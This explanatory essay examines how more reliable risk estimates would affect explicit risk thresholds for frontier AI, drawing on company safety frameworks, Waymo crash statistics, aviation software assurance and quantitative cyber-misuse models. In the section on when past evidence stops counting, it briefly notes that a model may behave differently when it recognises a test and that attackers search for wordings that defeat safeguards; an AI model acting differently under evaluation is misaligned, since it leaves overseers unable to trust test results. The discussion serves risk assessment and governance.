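# How more reliable AI risk estimates would change the role of explicit risk thresholds in governance decisions

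## What a risk threshold is and why AI developers rarely decide by one

A risk threshold is a limit that a regulator or company sets in advance on the combined likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from the British nuclear industry. A member of the public's yearly risk of death from a single plant is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Operators must reduce any risk between those figures until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Aviation, shipping and spaceflight also have risk thresholds.

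Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing one, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has to judge whether the model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it might escape human control, and whether its safeguards are good enough. Releasing a model always means accepting some risk, but companies hardly ever say how much. They decide mainly by what the model can do, arguing that nobody can yet estimate the resulting harm well enough to base the decision on it. If risk estimates improved, that argument would weaken, and developers and regulators would have to decide how much weight to give the estimates.

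### Thresholds for computing power, capability and risk

Computing power is the easiest measure to set a threshold on. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can forecast before training starts. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. A general-purpose model above that threshold is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. But training compute is a poor guide to harm, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

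A capability threshold is a level of model ability, again fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safety measures. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. This wording comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), a comparison of company policies by the research organisation METR. Testers can check for such an ability before release, but they cannot infer from it how many people would try to misuse the model, how competent those people are, or how well society could absorb an attack.

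Koessler and colleagues offer a template for an AI risk threshold: the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y open. The template covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to a chosen baseline of risk that would exist without it.

You can't reliably tell which kind of threshold a company has from what it calls it. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for levels of capability. Meta uses the same term for thresholds defined by uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task. Google DeepMind comes closest to a hybrid of capability and risk thresholds. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, a model crosses its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when the uplift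 results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a measure of risk (the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success), but the definition gives no figure for it.

### What developers promised in Seoul and what they published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have joined since. The archived text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to setting thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Signatories also promise to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give examples of situations that would cross them. They commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk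 below the thresholds. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

A note at the end of the companies' Seoul commitments lets signatories define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, as long as someone can tell whether a model has breached them. A company can therefore meet the commitments in full without estimating a probability, which removes much of the pressure to do so.

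Most signatories have published a framework. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories have no framework, including all three Chinese companies. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, two firms had taken partial steps. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. These counts go out of date quickly because companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's policy, for example, went to version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

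NVIDIA's framework has "risk thresholds", but they don't state the likelihood of any specific harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, lists them as scores from 1 to 5. The score depends on the model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. A model that scores 4 needs approval from the head of a business unit, and one that scores 5 needs approval from an independent committee.

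In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. These criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from established precedents, while the methods of risk analysis for frontier AI are still being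 worked out. If so, difficulty measuring risk does hold companies back, although it also gives them a convenient excuse.

Later sources report little change. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still find that developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which capture the possibility of a harm but tend to leave out its likelihood. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) described the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. This falls short of a specific provision in the Seoul text that companies explain how they chose their thresholds. They could give that explanation without estimating harm.

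### Why capability thresholds prevailed

The industry's account comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that aviation regulators can limit catastrophic failures per flight-hour because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI, it says, has little history, may fail in unprecedented ways, and does harm through social interactions that are hard to model. The Forum therefore calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, since capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and are easier to measure than risk. It adds that if robust estimation methods appear, risk thresholds could provide "a more direct foundation for decision-making". The Forum's members have an obvious interest in this conclusion, because a risk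 threshold would bind them. Independent researchers reached much the same conclusion in 2024, but the Forum cites them, so the two accounts hardly count as separate evidence.

Those researchers, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by the capability thresholds. They argue that risk thresholds should play a more direct part as estimates become more reliable. In their terms, a company uses a risk threshold directly when it compares a risk estimate with the threshold to make a decision about a particular model, and indirectly when it uses the threshold to help set capability thresholds and the safety measures tied to them. In either use, the threshold may inform the decision, as one consideration among several, or determine it.

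An invented case shows how the four combinations differ. A company wants to sell access to a new model. Its risk threshold concerns the chance that criminals cause a billion dollars of damage in a single cyberattack within the next year. No release may raise that chance by more than one percentage point. In testing, the model completes 14 of 20 simulated break-ins. The company also has a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how the hazard leads to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. Using the test result in the risk model, the company estimates that the release would raise the chance of such an attack by 1.4 percentage points.

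When the threshold is used directly, someone compares the estimate of 1.4 with the threshold of 1. If the threshold determines the decision, the company holds the model back until extra safeguards bring the estimate down, whatever the directors think of the figure. If the threshold only informs the decision, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, possibly one with a veto, or run another round of tests with outside evaluators. The directors may then still release the model, because they doubt the estimate or because a competitor is about to release something similar.

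With indirect use, the company consults the risk threshold earlier, when it sets the capability threshold, so it doesn't compare 1.4 with anything at release. It used its risk model to calculate the test score at which the added risk would reach one point, which was 12 out of 20. If the risk threshold determines the capability threshold, the capability threshold is 12, and a model that scores 14 needs the safeguards that come with crossing it. If the risk threshold only informs the capability threshold, the company may set it at 15, because the same skill is valuable to people who defend networks or because the company has good reason to distrust the calculation. The company then releases the model without additional safeguards. The release condition, meaning who gets access and under what safeguards, therefore varies across the four cases even though the evidence about the model is the same.

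For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions in both uses, not determine them. They argue that capability test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. This is true of the test score, but the indirect route still relies on a risk estimate. In the invented case, the 12 comes from the same risk model as the 1.4 and has the same errors. The company does gain a rule that testers can apply, and the chance to argue about the estimate before a particular product depends on it. But a capability threshold can go out of date while everyone is still following it, so Koessler and colleagues keep direct comparison as a supplementary check.

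Developers already judge risk when deciding whether to release a model, but they describe this as a judgement about safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two steps. Testers first establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the company assesses whether its safeguards make deployment acceptable. At the second step, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. Answering that requires some idea of how much risk remains and how much is too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise observes that risk thresholds in AI developers' frameworks generally are often implicit in the response a company chooses, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

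### Which objections better estimates would answer

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons for making the threshold explicit. First, a limit on harm addresses what the public has at stake, whereas a limit on capability may catch a harmless skill and miss a dangerous one. Second, it puts different hazards into one unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not spend heavily on one and neglect a worse one. They concede that estimates alone, with no threshold, would achieve this. Third, with a threshold, somebody has to act on the estimate. Fourth, because the limit is set before the risk is estimated, a company cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Fifth, a regulator who sets a limit on risk can leave the choice of safeguards to the company, which avoids locking in immature ones, although the regulator then needs the expertise to check the company's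 numbers.

They set four objections against these. The most serious is that estimating the risks of frontier AI is extremely hard. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement. Researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. Better data, better methods and more sharing could reduce all these gaps in information. Researchers could start with near misses and small-scale harms, which are more common than disasters.

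Another objection is that a frontier model, like electricity, has too many uses for anyone to foresee, and that its maker is not answerable for all of them. Only the point about foresight concerns measurement. Even if an economist could predict exactly how many people would lose their jobs because of a new model, someone would still have to decide whether those losses count toward the developer's risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a rule that would count only harm arising directly from a model's development, deployment or use, which would exclude job losses, but they admit that the boundary can be unclear.

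Choosing a baseline is the same sort of decision. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that its members used different ones. Anthropic compared risk before safeguards with a fixed baseline from 2023, while Meta asked whether a model enabled anything "net new" compared with existing tools, including rival models. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls risk creep. If ten releases each add 0.9 points to a risk, each passes a one-point limit, but together they add nine points. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that risk across the industry may rise undetected. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it holds a careful developer to an old standard even as careless developers change what tools are available. More exact measurements of all ten releases would not show which baseline to use.

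People are also tempted to produce low risk estimates when a release depends on them. Better methods leave less room to understate the risk, but the temptation grows the more the estimate influences the decision. Estimators therefore need to be more independent when a threshold determines the decision than when it only informs it.

Measurement helps least with the last objection, that people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Their views depend on how they value a life, how they weigh future generations and how cautious they want to be when they know little. Regulators disagree even in industries with far more data than AI. The yearly likelihood they accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have a better claim than companies to choose the figure, and point out that companies already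 choose one, without saying so, whenever they release a model.

### How reliable an estimate has to be

No one can tell whether risk estimates have become more reliable without first defining "reliable". To settle a release decision, an estimate must pass five tests, and a good result on one does not make up for failing another.

Risk estimates have to be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of a hundred events that forecasters give a 1% chance, about one should occur. Forecasters can't check this by waiting for catastrophes, but they can check their estimates of the more frequent steps that lead to one, such as how often an attempted intrusion succeeds. Even if those estimates are accurate, the risk model may still combine them incorrectly.

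An estimate also has to be more precise the closer it is to the threshold. With the one-point limit, an estimate of 0.02 points that may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction stays safely below the limit. With the same error, the invented release's estimate of 1.4 points could mean anything from 0.14 to 14, so we can't tell whether the risk exceeds the limit. Rough estimates would therefore be enough for models that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but models near the threshold need much better ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and they find that company frameworks often lack a safety margin to allow for error.

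Other assessors must be able to reproduce the estimate closely enough that a second team with the same evidence would put the risk on the same side of the limit. Sharing that evidence is difficult at present because companies and governments each hold knowledge the other lacks. One remedy is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, because outsiders can examine it line by line. Agreement between teams doesn't prove the estimate is right, since they may share a faulty risk model.

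People with a stake in a risk estimate must not be able to steer it. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among assessors. For a biological attack, different assessors would estimate how a model affects the ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release of the weapon, and none would be asked for the total risk. A regulator can also bring in outside assessors or make its own estimate, which may be the only way to verify a company's.

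Finally, the estimate has to stay valid after the model or its use changes. Test results describe a model on one day, with the tools that the testers gave it. They also depend on capability elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. After release, the developer may improve the model, customers connect it to new software, and attackers look for ways around the safeguards. The developer may also publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run. This gives the model to people whom the company would have refused as customers, and an estimate for paid access does not cover their use. A company that wants to decide by an estimate has to state which changes would invalidate it and produce a new estimate when they happen.

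## Driverless cars and aircraft software: how much testing it takes to show a low rate of harm

Driverless cars are AI systems whose harm people can count. Crashes happen at a known time and place, somebody usually records them, and operators know how far their cars have driven. Dividing crashes by miles gives a risk estimate that doesn't depend on guesses about what criminals intend. The remaining statistical problem is how long a system must run without causing a rare harm before anyone can call the rate low.

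### The rule of three

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial. A trial could be a mile of driving, an hour of flight or one request to a chatbot. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

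Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 100 trials without a failure give a bound of 3% and 1,000 give 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 sets of n trials would have no failures. The bound is not a best estimate, because the true rate may be far lower. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester then needs nearly 60% more trials to support the original claim.

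*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

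The figure of 275 million miles is for the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until it had been involved in 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count shrinks only with its square root ((1.96/0.2)² = 96). At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if they are only 5% safer. The human rate also changes during the test. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

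Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that driverless cars were safe in terms of deaths or injuries. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, but that is a lower bound for cars that never injure anyone, and Google's test cars had already been in two crashes with injuries. A comparison with human drivers seemed possible only for crashes in general, and even that might take years. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

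### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, and the total is almost the same as the distance in the RAND calculation. The table applies the rule of three to three severities of harm. The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the death rate is RAND's national figure.

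| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match it | Expected at the human rate over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | about 58 | about 3 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | about 3 | no separate figure |

The data are sufficient to show a clear reduction in injuries of any kind. The estimated reduction is 82%, and chance variation in a count of 183 puts it between roughly 79% and 85%. The human benchmark is a bigger source of error. Many crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human figure, assuming that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

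For serious injuries the reduction is 95%, but that figure is based on three crashes. If we treat the human rate as exactly known, a count of three is compatible with a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and it leaves a case as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to about 91%, but no plausible correction would raise Waymo's rate to that of human drivers.

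Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately with statistical significance. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would fall just short of proving that Waymo does better. The national rate also includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles, which makes it a poor comparison for taxis on city streets. A large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but this is inferred from how crashes work and is not established by the death count.

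The benefit also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. Front-to-rear collisions were only 48% below the human rate, with 88 compared with 169 expected. Other drivers probably caused most of those 88. According to Smart Cities Dive, an independent study found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

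The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, carried out that study. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers reviewed crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, they judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. A second team, using its own method, also found that Waymo did better than the human benchmark, but both analyses rely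 on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, much of the difference may show only that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo defends the benchmark as the status quo on the same roads. The benchmark uses passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's taxis drive most. The objection about old cars has a fair answer in an insurance study by Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, which compared 25 million driverless miles with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims. That comparison still includes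 drunk and distracted drivers. Including them makes sense for a city deciding whether to let in robotaxis, which may care about the traffic it has now, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a sober friend needs a comparison with sober drivers.

Waymo decides whether new software is "safe enough" before release, using acceptance criteria and a safety case rather than any of these figures. It treats the crash record as a later check on that judgement. So even where the harm can be counted, the count comes too late for the release decision. Waymo could collect it only because it started in one city, where a mistake would have hurt few people and the company could have called the cars back.

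### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft regulators set a much stricter limit. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the figure in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided by 100, so the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each condition separately.

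By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion flight hours takes three billion flight hours without a failure. Flying continuously, one aircraft would need about 342,000 years to log those hours, and a thousand aircraft would need about 342 years.

For hardware, engineers avoid the problem by testing components separately and combining the results. Suppose an aircraft has three separate power supplies, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any given hour. Testers can establish that figure with about 3,000 hours on a test bench without a failure. If the supplies fail independently, multiplying the three probabilities gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail in the same hour.

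This method doesn't work for software, because software doesn't wear out. It fails in situations that its designers got wrong, so three computers running the same program will all fail together. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined possible ways around this problem. One was to have separate teams write separate versions of the program. But in experiments, these versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, and proving that two versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as this approach was meant to save. Another was to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli found that this also required impossible amounts of testing.

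Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that a rational assessor who starts with no particular opinion and watches a program run for some time without failing should give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give modest support for expecting another thousand, and almost none for expecting a billion. To claim more, the assessor must already have had strong grounds for confidence. Good design and careful review provide some grounds, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no sound way to derive from them a failure probability anywhere near one in a billion.

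This argument matters for AI risk models, which also multiply the probabilities of separate steps. Multiplication lets people estimate the probability of an event too rare to observe, but only if they know how the steps depend on each other. If the same flaw in a model defeats both its refusals and the filter that checks its answers, multiplying the two failure rates makes the system look much safer than it is.

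### Levels of assurance and levels of capability

Aviation regulators responded by no longer asking for the software's failure probability. The FAA accepts an industry standard called DO-178C, under which developers assign each piece of software a development assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet and document 71 objectives at Level A, 62 at Level C, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. At Level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. According to the standard, meeting a level does not justify claiming a failure rate.

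One aeroplane can thus involve both direct and indirect uses of a risk threshold. For hardware, engineers compare a calculated probability with the one-in-a-billion limit. For software, they use the severity scale behind that limit to determine the required level of work.

Capability thresholds for AI, like assurance levels for aircraft software, replace a probability that somebody has judged unmeasurable with something an inspector can check. An assurance level is based on the damage a failure would do and prescribes how to build the software, whereas a capability threshold is based on what a finished model can do and prescribes safeguards around it. Aircraft software also has a narrow, written specification that defines correct behaviour for testers, but nobody can write one for a general-purpose model.

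Assurance levels, like capability thresholds, are only as good as the judgement about severity behind them. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on its 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 review of the safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Two crashes killed 346 people. The software had met its specification, so testing the code more rigorously against that specification would not have helped.

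The aviation industry discovered this mistake through terrible accidents, because airliners fly so many hours that errors eventually show up in the record. Decades of such records suggest that Level A software fails very rarely, which no one could have proved in advance. Frontier AI developers have no comparable record.

### When past evidence stops counting

The rule of three holds only under three assumptions, all easy to violate: that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that test conditions resemble those of use.

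If a developer sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate at which it complies. But if the 300 requests are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the developer has run only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%. Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale, because an error in a shared map or program can affect the whole fleet at once.

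A software update breaks the second assumption. Strictly speaking, it resets n to zero, and counting the earlier miles requires an engineering judgement that nothing relevant has changed. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its serious-injury rate is about 0.011 per million miles. If an update made this rate ten times worse, there would still be a 58% chance of no serious-injury crash over the next five million miles, and the pooled average would hardly move. Aviation software developers handle changes more conservatively. They analyse what a modification could affect and verify those parts again, although this doesn't produce a new failure rate either. AI companies that keep updating a released model have the same problem as Waymo, but they lack a record comparable to its miles.

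Waymo's results cover surface streets in five urban areas with little snow, and do not yet cover freeways. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The assumption that test conditions match real use fails more badly when people misuse a system on purpose. A million ordinary conversations give no bound on how often safeguards will fail against an attacker who searches for a wording that works. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

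The amount of testing needed also depends on how widely the system is used. If a developer runs 3,000 representative trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, that bound allows 10,000 failures a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a failure does, so developers can't plan the testing until somebody has said how much harm is acceptable.

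### What the law asks of driverless cars

American federal law has no such figure for driverless cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes, but IIHS points out that they do not have to report how many miles they drive or whether a person was at the wheel. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current system of collecting data was not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. A regulator would have to make companies disclose their mileage before it could enforce a limit on crashes per mile.

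The European Union has come closer to a risk threshold. Its 2022 implementing regulation on automated driving systems requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable, so the figure informs approval but does not determine it. Showing by driving alone that a system meets the figure would take 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's entire record comes to about 11 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

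Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 states its safety standard in words. Ministers must draw up safety principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads will be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. Waymo's comparison with average traffic is relevant to the second aim. The first is stricter, because a careful and competent driver is neither drunk nor looking at a phone, and the available data are not enough to test it. Police records can show how many crashes involved alcohol, but calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers also requires knowing how far they drive. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but says it cannot readily produce a matching crash rate because the mileage data do not exist.

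## AI-assisted cyberattacks: building an estimate of expected harm

Victims report cybercrime losses to the police, insurers pay claims and security firms investigate break-ins, but few of the resulting records show whether AI made a difference to an attack. Nobody can observe the same year both with and without a new model on the market. To estimate how much harm a release would add, analysts therefore have to combine estimates of how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed and how much harm each successful attack causes. Where evidence for one of these is missing, they have to rely on judgement.

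### From a test score to a sum of money

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, published a general six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025). Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They then break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In the third step, they estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, to get the baseline risk.

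The fourth step is to pick indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a public test. In the fifth, experts judge how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score, using expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws values at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to give a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure. The result might be a 90% chance that a model with a certain score causes more than $1 billion of expected damage a year, which a regulator can compare directly with a risk threshold.

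Because the steps of an attack depend on each other, the SaferAI team multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Each expert estimates the chance that a step works given that the attacker has completed the one before. The formula is exact when every step is necessary, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the experts can reason about conditional probabilities. Some steps also happen several times in one attack. An intruder may move from one computer to the next a dozen times, and the experts give a single probability for all those moves together.

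Murray and colleagues admit that they have little data on harm from AI to check such a risk model against, but argue that figures at least make checking possible. If someone estimates that damage will rise tenfold and it stays flat, others can look for the mistake. A forecast of "significantly" more damage is much harder to prove wrong.

### Nine experts and a language model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two public tests as indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the paper ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, although two of the nine scenarios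 begin with phishing.

The team asked 43 security specialists to estimate uplift, and the nine who agreed worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert gave about 50 best guesses, along with the lowest and highest plausible values and a level of confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again. Since this takes weeks or months per scenario, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, produce estimates while playing five invented security experts. The model's estimates are the only uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios.

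In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attacks, and in others from attacks succeeding more often or doing more damage. The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI's dangerous abilities, so they don't show how much harm safeguards would prevent.

To validate these results, the team had one specialist check all the language model's uplift figures for implausible values, and compared the figures with the human estimates for the ransomware scenario. The probabilities agreed well, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten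 times as high as the model's. Estimates that differ this much, even when based on the same evidence, can easily fall on opposite sides of a risk threshold.

The humans also disagreed with each other. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range. Some did so consistently (a rank correlation of 0.8 between distance and width), while others hardly did (0.08). One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size. Another gave the same uplift for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues point out that even perfect agreement would not show that the estimates were well calibrated, since all nine might be far from the truth. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now, and published them so that specialists could see where they disagree.

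When the team ran its estimates, the best model had solved 55% of Cybench, one of the two indicators. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, so the test could barely distinguish newer models from one another.

### The $67.9 billion estimate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the structure of the SaferAI method without the expert panel or the simulation. It estimates how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add each year if anyone could buy access to it. The authors chose nearly all the inputs themselves. They describe these inputs as priors that illustrate the method, and warn against basing release decisions on them without independent validation.

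The estimate of expected harm starts from a published figure for the cost of cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure combines global spending on cybersecurity with results from surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the whole world. It leaves out losses that are hard to price, such as stolen trade secrets. Losses reported to the FBI came to only $16.6 billion in 2024, but many victims never report.

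The authors then divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate what AI would add to each:

added harm = extra attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The phishing estimate is based on an assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. AI is assumed to increase the number of attempts by 20%, or 16 million. Of these extra attempts, 12% succeed, and the 1.92 million successes add $19.2 billion at the same cost per success. The table groups the ten types by attacker skill.

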